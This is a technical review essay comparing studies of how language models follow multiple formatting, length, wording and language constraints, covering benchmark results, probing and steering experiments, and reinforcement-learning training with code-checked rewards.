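To compare categories, Vasileva divides each compliance rate by the rate for the same constraint alone. Structural constraints lose 7.3% of their starting rate with each added constraint and lexical ones lose 3.6%, a ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). The decline varies among lexical constraints, though. Spelling a word with the first letters of sentences also fixes the number of sentences, and compliance with it declines much as it does for a structural constraint.

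Compliance with required words also declines slowly in another test. Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write business reports that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Kutomanov notes that when given 500 words, the best models still included 68% of them. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' compliance was stable up to a certain number of words and then declined more sharply.

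In an abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Vasileva reports a different order, based on 30 constraints and 14 models. Compliance with relational constraints, such as logic puzzles, declines fastest, at 2.4 times the rate for lexical ones. In the version with 36 constraints, relational constraints rank sixth of the eight categories.

Corrections to the checkers may explain much of this change. In the 30-constraint version, more than half of the logic puzzles had several valid solutions, but the checker accepted only one. Vasileva later fixed this, along with a fault that misread some JSON answers. Both faults affected relational constraints. The new constraints and the extra model could also have changed the order. Lexical constraints decline most slowly in the newer version, and the abstract also uses them as the slow end of its comparison. That finding therefore looks more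 secure than the claim about which category declines fastest.

Vasileva argues that compliance declines fastest for constraints a model has to keep tracking throughout the text. Her evidence is that the gap between partial credit and full compliance predicts how fast compliance declines, with a correlation of −0.58. But part of this correlation is built in, because the full-compliance figure averages over all loads. A constraint with a fast decline will therefore have a lower figure and tend to show a larger gap. A constraint's success rate on its own predicts the decline almost as well, with a correlation of 0.57. The explanation is still plausible for counting sentences, where one mistake anywhere is enough to fail.

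### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva also argues that failures are nearly independent, so the rate of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the separate compliance rates. The averages don't fit this. With eight constraints and a mean compliance rate of 40.7%, independence would mean that about 0.08% of replies meet all eight (0.407⁸). The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

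Averaging over unequal models produces some of this difference. Suppose one model follows 80% of its constraints and another follows none. Their mean rate is 40%, but the first model satisfies all eight constraints in 17% of its replies, so the pair averages over 8%. Raising the mean rate to the eighth power gives a much lower figure because it doesn't account for the few strong models that supply nearly all the full successes. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%.

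Prompts can be unequal in the same way. If a model refuses some prompts outright and does well on others, its failures bunch together in the same replies, which leaves more replies with no failures at all. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. Differences within single models show that bunching of some kind occurs:

| Model | Constraints | Full success if failures were independent | Actual full success |
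|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 37% | At least 50% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 33% | At least 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 40% | At least 50% |

Vasileva measured the bunching directly for 601 pairs of constraints, using the correlation φ. φ is 0 if success on one constraint is unrelated to success on the other, and 1 if a model always passes or fails both. Vasileva calculated φ within each model and took the median across models for each pair. The mean of these medians was 0.067. Even correlations this small add up over eight constraints. If every pair in every model had a correlation of 0.067, a standard formula for correlated yes-or-no outcomes (the beta-binomial) would raise the predicted rate of full success from 1.5% to about 2.7%. The remaining gap may come from models whose failures bunch more than the median.

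Constraints that depend on the same feature of the text have the highest correlations. An exact number of sentences and an acrostic have a correlation of 0.50, because a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails both. The ICML abstract describes a companion test on images, in which the correlation between failures was 0.89 and models that misread a scene seemed to fail everything that depended on it.

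Only one pair had a φ below −0.05. A negative φ means that replies that follow one constraint tend to break the other, though Vasileva mistakenly reads it as a sign that the two are easier together. Such trade-offs are therefore rare among the pairs CSE tests. But φ doesn't show whether adding one constraint makes another harder or easier to follow, because it is calculated only from replies to prompts that contain both. If adding a JSON rule made every reply break a rule about headings, the heading verdict would never vary and φ would be undefined.

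### When the model runs out of room

CSE limited most models to 4,096 output tokens, including any reasoning they wrote before the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus got 16,384, and the larger budget alone moved it from tenth place to second, so its rank can't be fairly compared with those of models given the smaller budget.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved when Vasileva raised its output limit in a later experiment. It lost 27% of its compliance rate with each added constraint under the original limit, and 12% under the higher one. The rate at which it satisfied every constraint fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it finishes its answer, or the checker may score its reasoning instead of an essay. If longer lists of constraints prompt longer reasoning, these failures would look just like a declining ability to follow instructions.

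Other models probably also need more than 4,096 tokens. When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning for two Qwen3.5 models, the models' average reply grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. The 27-billion-parameter version's rate of full success rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. Reasoning seems to help models meet several constraints at once, but only if they have enough tokens to finish.

MOSAIC may have a similar problem. Purpura and colleagues find that Qwen3 has the highest compliance when given one to about six constraints, results fluctuate with seven to 15 constraints, and nearly all models decline above 15. The decline is steepest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models they describe as designed for reasoning. They ran both with default settings, so a length limit could have contributed to the decline by cutting off replies, but the paper doesn't report how many were cut off.

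### Clashes and synergies

Purpura and colleagues report several clashes between constraints in MOSAIC's prompts. In five of the seven models, responses that include the required keywords are less likely to hit the Flesch target, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.34. This is because the Flesch formula gives lower scores to text with longer words. In a 180-word email, replacing a word of average length with "flexibility", one of the keywords for the savings account, lowers Reading Ease by about 1.6 points. Three such replacements would lower it by about half the width of the ten-point target range. In the other two models, Claude and Gemini, any such correlation is below the paper's reporting threshold of 0.2.

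The evidence for a clash between the start marker and JSON is weaker. The two correlate at −0.53 in Qwen3 but at 0.63 in Claude. Both models score 100% on the marker, so these figures, like Gemini's correlation between the marker and the dash rule, can't come from the verdicts behind the published compliance rates.

Some of the synergies are also doubtful. In DeepSeek-R1, compliance with the rule to have a clear purpose and compliance with the rule to use unambiguous language have a correlation of 0.87, but the model broke each rule only two or three times in about 2,000 responses. For Mixtral, which failed more often, the correlation is 0.58. GPT-4o-mini judged compliance with both rules, so an email's overall quality could have affected both scores.

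Several differences in design could explain why MOSAIC finds clashes and CSE finds almost none:

- CSE removes many of the likeliest clashes before testing. It has no readability target, and its filter blocks incompatible formats.
- Taking the median over 15 models hides a clash that affects only a few of them. A pair that clashes in Qwen3 but not in Claude could come out near zero.
- Each pair of constraints appears together in roughly 100 of CSE's prompts, against about 1,300 of MOSAIC's, so CSE would struggle to detect a moderate clash in a single model.

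A third benchmark tests pairs more directly. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, compared how often a model followed two rules together with how often it followed each alone:

interaction = rate for both together − (rate for A alone × rate for B alone)

One study tested all 231 pairs of 22 rules that code can check. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than expected on 26 of the other 216 (12%), so rules can clash even when it is possible to satisfy both. Unlike the φ coefficient, this comparison with expected performance detects a rule that always fails when another is present.

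Some of these clashes may depend on the checker. Sonnet always complied when asked only for exactly five bullets or only for a section with at least two assumptions, but it never satisfied both together. The checker accepts any list marker as a bullet, so it probably counted the assumptions as bullets too. A reply with three bullets and two assumptions would then pass, but few people would read the request that way.

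Anand and Chattaraj also combined up to 20 rules at random without removing impossible combinations. Average compliance was about 96% with one rule. With 20, it fell to 60% for Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But the JSON rule alone is incompatible with nine of the others. Even a perfect model could follow only about 55% of a typical list of 20 if it used JSON, or just over 80% if it ignored JSON and a few other rules. Sonnet's 60% may therefore be due more to conflicts between the rules than to the model's limitations.

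GPT-5-mini's 20% needs another explanation, because it had the fewest clashes of the three models. The paper attributes its decline to accumulation, but an accumulation of independent failures lowers the share of replies that satisfy every rule without changing the average compliance rate. Something about long lists must have made each rule harder for this model to follow.

### Does the order matter?

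Purpura and colleagues report that the Llama models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 follow constraints near the start of the list more often (a primacy effect), while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude do better on later ones (a recency effect). In CSE, position has almost no effect. The correlation between a constraint's position and compliance has an average absolute value of 0.03, and its sign changes from one load to another.

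MOSAIC's method can make a primacy effect appear when none exists. Its figure for the first position averages over prompts of every length, but its figure for the 20th comes only from prompts with 20 constraints. If compliance falls as lists grow longer, later positions will look worse even if order makes no difference. Vasileva avoids this by comparing positions only among prompts with the same number of constraints.

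The recency effects are harder to dismiss, because this bias would make them look smaller. But only about 200 prompts per model have a 20th constraint, so the sudden drop that Purpura and colleagues report for Claude and Gemini between positions 19 and 20 could be partly noise.

CSE appears to pool all 15 models in its analysis, which would weaken its result because a primacy effect in some models could cancel out a recency effect in others. In earlier work on lists of required words, Kutomanov reported that GPT-4 included early words more often, while Llama 3 8B favored late ones. Position may also matter more in longer lists. In Jaroslawicz and colleagues' test, models neglected later words most when lists had 150 to 200 words, whereas CSE used at most twelve constraints.

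The order of difficulty may matter even if position alone doesn't. *Order Matters* (2025) rearranged the constraints within a prompt, and Kutomanov reports that models did best when the harder ones came first. Vasileva cites the same study as finding differences of up to 25%. Random shuffling, as in CSE, mixes hard-to-easy lists with easy-to-hard ones, so averaging the results by position could hide this effect.

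## The same constraint in other words and other languages

MOSAIC measures compliance rates precisely, but it uses only one wording of each rule. If the bank's team words its rule differently, the published rate may not apply.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested how much the phrasing of a word-count rule affects whether models follow it. Their test, WISE, has 100 short factual questions, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Up to thirteen models answered each question three times per wording of the rule, and a program counted the words in each reply. The question, target, settings and checker stayed the same across wordings.

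### Ten ways to ask for the same length

The table shows average compliance for eleven models, based on 3,300 replies per wording. N stands for the number of words.

| Wording | How the number appears | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | "exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | "exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | "exactly N words" | 46.9% |
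| Never use more or fewer than N words | "N words" | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | "N words" | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | "N words" | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | "N words" | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | N alone, at the end | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | N alone, at the end | 25.2% |
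| Use no word count except N | N alone, at the end | 18.7% |

Negation can't be the whole cause, because "Do not fail to" does as well as the plain instruction. The middle column predicts the order better. Wordings that contain "exactly N words" do best, those with only "N words" come next, and those ending in a bare number do worst. Zhan and colleagues don't propose this grouping, and a pattern found in ten sentences after seeing the results could be a coincidence.

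Their control experiment gives it some support. Nine models followed "Answer using exactly N words" 54.9% of the time. They followed a longer positive sentence, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", 48.2% of the time. For "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", the rate was 36.7%, a loss of 18 points without any negation. The two longer sentences are almost the same length, so length explains only about 7 of the 18 points. The rate for "Avoid using any number of words other than N" was only slightly lower, at 33.8%.

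Not every model fits the pattern. In the control experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% on that "avoid" sentence and 36% on the positive sentence that ends in a number. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 5% and 22%.

People understood the difficult wordings. Five annotators read six of them, each with four different target word counts, which gave 20 judgments per wording. In at least 18 of the 20, the annotator took the wording to require exactly N words. The annotators did so in all 20 for "no length other than N words", but that wording still lowered the models' compliance by 12 points.

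Failed replies also missed the target by more words. The average miss was about 1.4 words with the plain instruction and about 4.2 with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which is too far for a simple miscount. For example, when asked for a five-word answer, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." When told to "use no word count except" five, it wrote "Au".

Models may do better with phrases that appeared often in their training. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) tested a similar idea on models that write music in symbols. When the constraints were reworded, the share of pieces that met all of them fell by 12 percentage points in a model trained on one wording, but by only 5 in the same model before that training. Training on three wordings removed nearly all of the drop, though it lowered performance by about 6 points on problems that mixed constraints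 in new ways.

### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with three other rules on six models:

| Rule | Positive wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return only JSON with the listed fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

When models broke the keyword rule, they usually left the word out. They may have treated a warning against using it more or less than once as a warning against using it at all. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70% with the positive wording to 9% with "avoid", while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88% to 91%. The annotators didn't check the keyword wordings, so some of the fall could be due to wording that people would also find confusing.

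The range rule leaves room for small errors, and its rates moved less. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 74% to 49%.

For JSON, the "avoid" wording produced the highest compliance, which Zhan and colleagues take as evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the constraint. But the whole increase came from GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 7% to 55%, while the average of the other five models fell slightly. The low rates are mostly due to code fences, as in Verma's tests.

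### Different wordings, different rankings

Changing the wording also changes which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first of eleven models with the plain instruction, at 81%. With "Use no word count except N", it ranks fifth, at 24%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first. Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from sixth to last with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

When the plain instruction is reworded as "Use no word count except N", 13 of 54 pairs of models (24.1%) swap order in the ranking. Some swaps would happen without rewording, since 5 of the 55 pairs (about 9%) swapped when Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction twice. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" led to slightly fewer swaps than that (7.4%), so that wording shows no clear effect on the ranking.

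WISE adds two figures to the usual score:

worst-wording score = lowest compliance rate among the wordings tested

wording gap = highest compliance rate − lowest compliance rate

For the first six wordings that Zhan and colleagues tested, the worst-wording score is 28.9% and the gap is 21.2 points. For the second set, which combines two of those wordings with four new ones, the worst-wording score is 18.7% and the gap is 30.5 points.

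Both figures depend heavily on which wordings the researchers choose. Claude Opus 4.8 is the most robust of the eleven models on the first set, with a gap of 4 points, and the least robust on the second, with a gap of 57 points. Zhan and colleagues accept that these scores shouldn't be used as a universal leaderboard.

WISE also covers only answers of at most 12 words, and its 120-token cap leaves little room to draft and count. GPT-5.5 followed nearly every single constraint in Vasileva's benchmark but met the plain instruction in WISE only about 63% of the time, probably because it ran with reasoning turned off in WISE.

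The main results also leave out two Gemini models, whose saved replies averaged about three words whatever the target. The researchers didn't keep the raw responses, so they can't rule out a fault in their own software.

A model's compliance rate can change even when the wording doesn't. DeepSeek Chat followed the plain instruction 36% and 34% of the time in the first two experiments and 49% in the control experiment. No other model's rate changed nearly as much. DeepSeek may have changed the model behind that name.

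### Ten related prompts

Users rarely write sentences as odd as "Use no word count except eight". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested more ordinary variations with IFEval++. They kept IFEval's 541 prompts and used a model to write nine relatives of each:

- Three rephrase the prompt.
- Three add another compatible constraint, which the checker ignores.
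- Three change the constraint's value, such as the number of words, or put the same constraint in a different task.

Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on reliable@10, the best result of 46 models. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Some of that fall comes from having ten chances to fail. To measure how much, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times with four of the models.

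| Model | Passed the original prompt | Passed the same prompt all ten times | Passed all ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

For three of the four models, repetition alone accounts for at least half of the fall. It may account for less in practice, because the repeated runs used a more random setting than the runs on the related prompts.

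Rephrasing on its own did little harm. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rephrasings in 88.9% of groups, and GPT-5 did so in 90.4%. This doesn't contradict WISE, because a rephrasing can keep the key phrase, as when "with at least 400 words" becomes "should be at least 400 words long". Ordinary rewording therefore seems fairly safe for strong models, and unusual constructions are riskier.

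Dong and colleagues also report results by constraint, averaged over six models. Reliability was 3 points lower than average compliance for adding a title and 41 points lower for writing entirely in capitals. Models were already worse at writing in capitals, so we would expect a larger fall over ten prompts for that constraint.

Comparing JSON with all-lowercase text is fairer, because models got the two right about equally often (92.5% and 93.0%). They passed all ten related prompts in 57% of the JSON groups and 76% of the lowercase groups. But all six models passed between 9 and 11 of the 17 JSON groups despite large differences in their other scores, which suggests a problem with some of the prompts. In Dong and colleagues' JSON variants, a new task imposes the format indirectly, so the requirement may be unclear in a few of them.

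### When the language changes

Some constraints can't be translated into every language. Japanese, for example, has no capital letters. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) found that only 22 of 48 types of English constraint could be used unchanged in Chinese and Cantonese.

Dussolle and colleagues adapted old rules to French, Spanish and Japanese and wrote new ones. The ten rules with the lowest compliance were all language-specific, and most concerned individual characters or scripts. The table shows averages over eight models from 2024.

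| Rule | Language | Prompts | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the letter "ñ" a set number of times | Spanish | 4 | 0% |
| Use no katakana, the script for most foreign words | Japanese | 7 | 14% |
| Use no accents | French | 10 | 64% |
| Add a title | All three and English | 62 | 92% |
| Add a postscript | All three and English | 50 | 98% |

The low rates are rough because they come from so few prompts, but they are far below the rates for formatting rules. Dussolle and colleagues suggest that models may handle characters worse in other languages than in English. Their example doesn't show this, because it compares a rule to use "ñ" exactly five times with a rule to use "c" at least 60 times. The second rule has no upper limit, and "c" is a much more common letter.

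The ranking of models also depends on which rules are tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's o1 on the Japanese test overall, 77.0% to 75.7%. On the rules shared with English, o1 led 84.8% to 81.2%, so Sonnet's overall lead came entirely from the rules specific to Japanese.

Jayakumar and colleagues compared English with 14 Indian languages using translations of the same 321 prompts. Averaged over 22 models, the rate of full success was 82% in English and 55% in the Indian languages. The drop was smaller for GPT-5, from 95% to 89%, and larger for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82% to 38%.

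Compliance with formatting rules fell the least. In Hindi, the largest drop (28 points) was on rules about capital letters, which require a reply in English to a prompt in Hindi. Some models replied in Hindi, and others replied in English but got the capitals wrong. Compliance with the other groups of rules fell by 11 to 16 points.

Models were also much better at avoiding keywords than at including them. Jayakumar and colleagues conclude that models struggle to produce the exact word. Grammar may contribute, because many Indian languages change a word's ending according to its role in the sentence. When the ending differs, a checker that looks for one form would reject a required word and miss a forbidden one.

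These losses could come from reading the instruction or from writing the reply. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by independently varying the languages of the instruction, the source text and the reply among English, Spanish and Chinese. Across 20 models, compliance with simple rules, such as writing one sentence, changed by about 3 points with the instruction language and 1 point with the reply language. Overall success changed by 11 points with the reply language, mainly because models got the meaning wrong or mixed languages.

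*IFMTBench* (2026) found a similarly small effect when it gave translation instructions in seven languages. Each model's constraint scores varied by about 5 points across languages, and larger models' scores varied less. Strong models therefore seem to follow simple rules similarly well across widely used languages. Most of the large losses occur with small models, less common languages and rules about characters.

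### What a compliance rate describes

The rate for model m on constraint c should be written rate(m, c, w, l), where w is the wording and l is the language. Purpura and colleagues would add the constraint's position in the prompt.

WISE's second set of wordings shows how much wording can matter. If we split the variation in its 66 rates the same way as MOSAIC's, the model accounts for 66%, the wording for 21%, and particular pairings of model and wording for 13%. All the wordings express the same constraint, so a benchmark that used only one of them would miss the variation due to wording and to these pairings.

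Some of MOSAIC's 35% model-by-constraint interaction may therefore reflect how each model responds to a rule's wording rather than to the rule itself. With a different wording, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have come closer to Llama 3.3 70B on the dash rule. Finding out would require testing several wordings of each rule and counting only the differences between models that persist across them.

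## Shared or separate mechanisms: evidence from activations and from training

Compliance rates provide evidence on two of the four tests of the one-capability idea: model order and constraint order. The other two, shared signals and transfer, require access to a model's activations or its training.

### What a probe measures

The probes that look for shared signals are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. In the simplest kind, the activations at one layer and one token form a list of numbers h, and the probe computes

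score = w · h + b

If the score is above zero, the probe predicts that the reply complies. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to replies whose compliance they already know, without changing the model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a reply's activations lie.

Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes of this kind, and some slightly more complex ones, on three small models. Half of the models' replies complied, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

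| Probe | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for character count | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| Specialist for including a word | 68 | 73 | 75 |
| Specialist for topic | 60 | 66 | 69 |
| Average of all nine specialists | 71 | 75 | 76 |
| General probe | 63 | 68 | 72 |

The general probe does worse than most specialist probes, though it beats the topic specialist in every model. These figures are averages over all layers and token positions, including some where no probe could succeed, so the best individual probes are much more accurate.

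Even a good general probe wouldn't have proved that the signal is shared, because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for one set of weights to combine nine unrelated directions. A stricter test is to try each specialist probe on tasks it wasn't trained on. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that this transfer was mostly weak, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 78% to 87% accuracy on sentiment and on leaving out a word.

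They also erased the information that one probe relies on and retested another. The procedure fits a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations, and repeats until a new probe is right less than 55% of the time. The damage to the other probe is

share of useful accuracy lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

Most pairs of tasks barely affected each other, and the dependencies were often one-way. Erasing the general probe's information also did little harm to most specialist probes, which is the strongest evidence in the paper against a shared signal. But the experiment changes only what a second probe receives, not what the model writes, so it can't show which information the model itself uses.

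The tasks group partly by skill, but the groups differ between models. Character count, word count and JSON fall into the same group in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama. Leaving out a word and avoiding toxic language do so in all three models, perhaps because both require keeping something out of the text.

Signals for character count, word count, JSON and leaving out a word appear in the first layers, while those for topic, sentiment, toxicity, formality and including a word peak later. This roughly matches a split between structure and meaning. Oddly, leaving out a word and including one fall on opposite sides of the split, although both tasks use the same 16 words. In one of these tasks, correct and incorrect replies may differ in some superficial way that makes them easier for a probe to tell apart.

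### Is there a signal before the reply begins?

Rocchetti and Ferrara report that probes do no better than chance on the tokens between the prompt and the reply. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write and don't plan for it in advance.

Their method could not have found a signal before the reply begins. They collected a fixed set of replies, written by four models or taken from existing texts, and ran them through each model they studied. Most of the incorrect replies were correct answers to a different version of the prompt, such as a 20-word sentence where the prompt asked for five words. The same prompt therefore precedes both correct and incorrect replies. Activations before the reply depend only on the prompt, so no probe could use them to tell the two apart, whatever the model had planned.

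For the same reason, the signal during the reply shows that a model can recognize whether a text meets a rule, but not that it uses this recognition to control its own writing.

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) used replies that the models wrote themselves and did find a signal before generation. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

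The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of constraint, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on constraint types left out of the training. The scores on the left-out types stayed near chance even when the number of types was raised to 23. Heo and colleagues call the direction an "instruction-following dimension", but they doubt that it is global. Rocchetti and Ferrara cite this study as evidence for a dedicated dimension, but the two studies largely agree on transfer between constraints.

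Even the good scores on new tasks may not come from a signal about compliance. Compliance in the study varied widely by type of constraint, so a probe could do well by recognizing which rule the prompt contains. Suppose a model follows one rule 90% of the time and another 30%, and half the prompts contain each. A probe that only identified the rule would have an AUROC of 0.81, in the middle of the reported range, but it could not predict compliance with a new type of constraint.

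It is useful to compare the probe with a classifier that never sees the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success from activations before generation, includes two such baselines, one using the prompt's words and the other its length. For instruction-following, the clearest version of this check would compare successes and failures on the same constraint.

Heo and colleagues also found that their direction is more closely related to how a prompt is phrased than to how difficult the task or the rule is. This fits the large effects of wording in WISE and suggests that some of the variation before generation is in how well the model has encoded the request.

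### Steering one constraint at a time

Changing the activations and observing the output gives better evidence of what a model uses. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did this with four open models of up to 9 billion parameters:

1. They ran pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained an extra instruction, such as "ensuring the output is valid JSON".
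2. They subtracted the activations for the plain prompt from those for the prompt with the instruction, using the last token of each.
3. They averaged the differences over many pairs. The average is the steering vector for that instruction.
4. While the model answered a new request, they added the vector to the activations at one layer, for every token.

Without a written instruction, the models satisfied about 10% of the format rules by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, they complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and adding steering clearly helped two of the four models. The vectors therefore reproduce some of the instruction's effect, but written instructions work much better.

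Stolfo and colleagues computed separate vectors for JSON, lowercase, each language and each keyword. Each vector's effect generalized to new requests, but they didn't test whether the JSON vector improves compliance with any other constraint. Their results show that single constraints have their own usable representations, but neither support nor rule out a shared direction.

Length is a partial exception. A vector from instructions like "The answer should be brief" also made models more likely to obey limits of one to five sentences. But the vector pushes towards shorter text in general and doesn't represent a particular number. In one example, increasing its strength shortened a movie plot from 324 words to 23. The same limitation appeared with a rule to end on a specific sentence, because the sentence differed between prompts and the average vector couldn't contain it.

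The vector for "don't use this word" made the word more likely, so the researchers instead computed the vector for including the word and subtracted it. This suggests that the two instructions share a representation of the word itself, while the "don't" is harder to capture with one vector. It may also explain why Rana found that bans backfired in a minority of cases.

Heo and colleagues took a more general approach and pushed activations along their single instruction-following direction, which raised success rates only slightly. Pushing harder isn't an easy fix, because steering at a fixed strength can damage the rest of the text. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this "oversteering" and adjusts the strength at each step to avoid it.

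| Study | New requests, same constraint | New type of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Vectors raise compliance | Mostly untested; "be brief" helps with sentence limits |
| Rocchetti and Ferrara | Specialists average 71% to 76% accuracy on familiar tasks | Mostly weak, but up to 87% for a few pairs |

### What small models can't settle

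A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes couldn't recover which squares held black and white pieces, though more complex probes made errors on as few as 1.7% of squares. Linear probes succeeded once researchers asked which pieces belonged to the player about to move. A general signal for compliance might likewise exist in a form that nobody has looked for.

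The results may also depend on model size. Llama, the largest of Rocchetti and Ferrara's models, has the best general probe, and its signals are mostly absent from ordinary text without instructions. In Qwen, the smallest, many of the directions that supposedly mark compliance are just as active in ordinary text. The shared part could therefore grow with scale, but Rocchetti and Ferrara think that larger models instead organize their separate skills better. Three models from three different families aren't enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and none of them is close to the size of current frontier models or reasons before answering.

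All their prompts also contain a single constraint. Whatever a model does to keep track of ten rules at once would not show up.

### Training with a checker as the reward

Transfer is easier to test, because it requires only compliance rates before and after training. Most recent studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which code scores the model's replies. The usual algorithm, GRPO, favors replies that score above the average of their group, as in Qiu and colleagues' readability training. For a constraint such as the dash rule, the reward is 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it, and each reply's advantage over its group is

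advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 emails use dashes correctly, each of the four has an advantage of 1.7 and each of the others has −0.6. If none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model therefore can't learn a rule this way unless it already follows the rule sometimes.

Pyatkin and colleagues used this method to test how well training carries over to the 58 constraint types in IFBench. Models that do well on IFEval score much lower on these. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scores 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, and GPT-4.1's drop is almost as large. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to IFEval's 25 types. But many of the new constraints are harder, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables or including ten palindromes, so the drop alone doesn't show how much is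 due to overfitting.

Their training results are more informative. They wrote 29 further constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's. Starting from an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B, they got these scores on IFBench:

| IFBench category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Individual words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
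| Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| **Whole benchmark** | **25.5%** | **44.6%** |

Skill carries over to rules outside the training set, but some of those rules closely resemble training rules. One training rule requires a palindrome, and a test rule requires ten. Another training rule requires copying the text between two character positions, and the test version uses word positions. A third rule, which requires a keyword at a given place in a given sentence, appears in both sets in almost the same words. Part of the 41-point gain on word rules probably comes from these similarities.

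### Which training choices help

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though no prompt in either benchmark has more than three. One possible reason is that the reward adds up the constraints a reply satisfies, so more of the prompts produce a mix of better and worse replies to learn from.

The evidence that training on more types of constraint helps is less clear. Pyatkin and colleagues kept the 29 IFTrain types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Scores on IFEval rose with the number added, but scores on IFBench changed much less. They conclude that variety improves generalization. That may be right for varied skills, but adding more rules of the kinds found in IFEval doesn't seem to help much with other kinds.

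The range of values used in training also matters. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the tested range, while a model trained on a wider range that included the tested values did at least as well as the latter. Following even a single rule therefore depends partly on skills tied to particular numbers.

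They also trained the model with one category of IFEval constraints left out at a time. Leaving out length or keyword rules hurt performance most, while leaving out capitalization or formatting rules made almost no difference. The model had little left to learn about formatting, since it already followed 94% of IFEval's formatting rules before this training, compared with 69% of its length rules. The result is therefore only weak evidence that formatting skills come from training on other rules.

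GRPO's advantage over DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, was much larger on familiar rules than on unfamiliar ones. On the same prompts, GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench. A developer who looked only at IFEval would greatly overestimate GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar rules.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on IFBench after training on two kinds of prompts than after training on either kind alone. It scored 45.9% after training on single requests, 34.7% after training on conversations in which the user asks for a rewrite, and 54.8% after training on both.

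### Practice across prompts and conversations

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) varies both the constraints in a prompt and how the prompt presents them. It can show them through examples, list them, or work them into the request. Across 18 models, average scores were 63% with examples, 57% with lists and 52% when the constraints were part of the request. The benchmark also has four levels of difficulty, and average scores fell from 81% with one kind of constraint to 37% with four.

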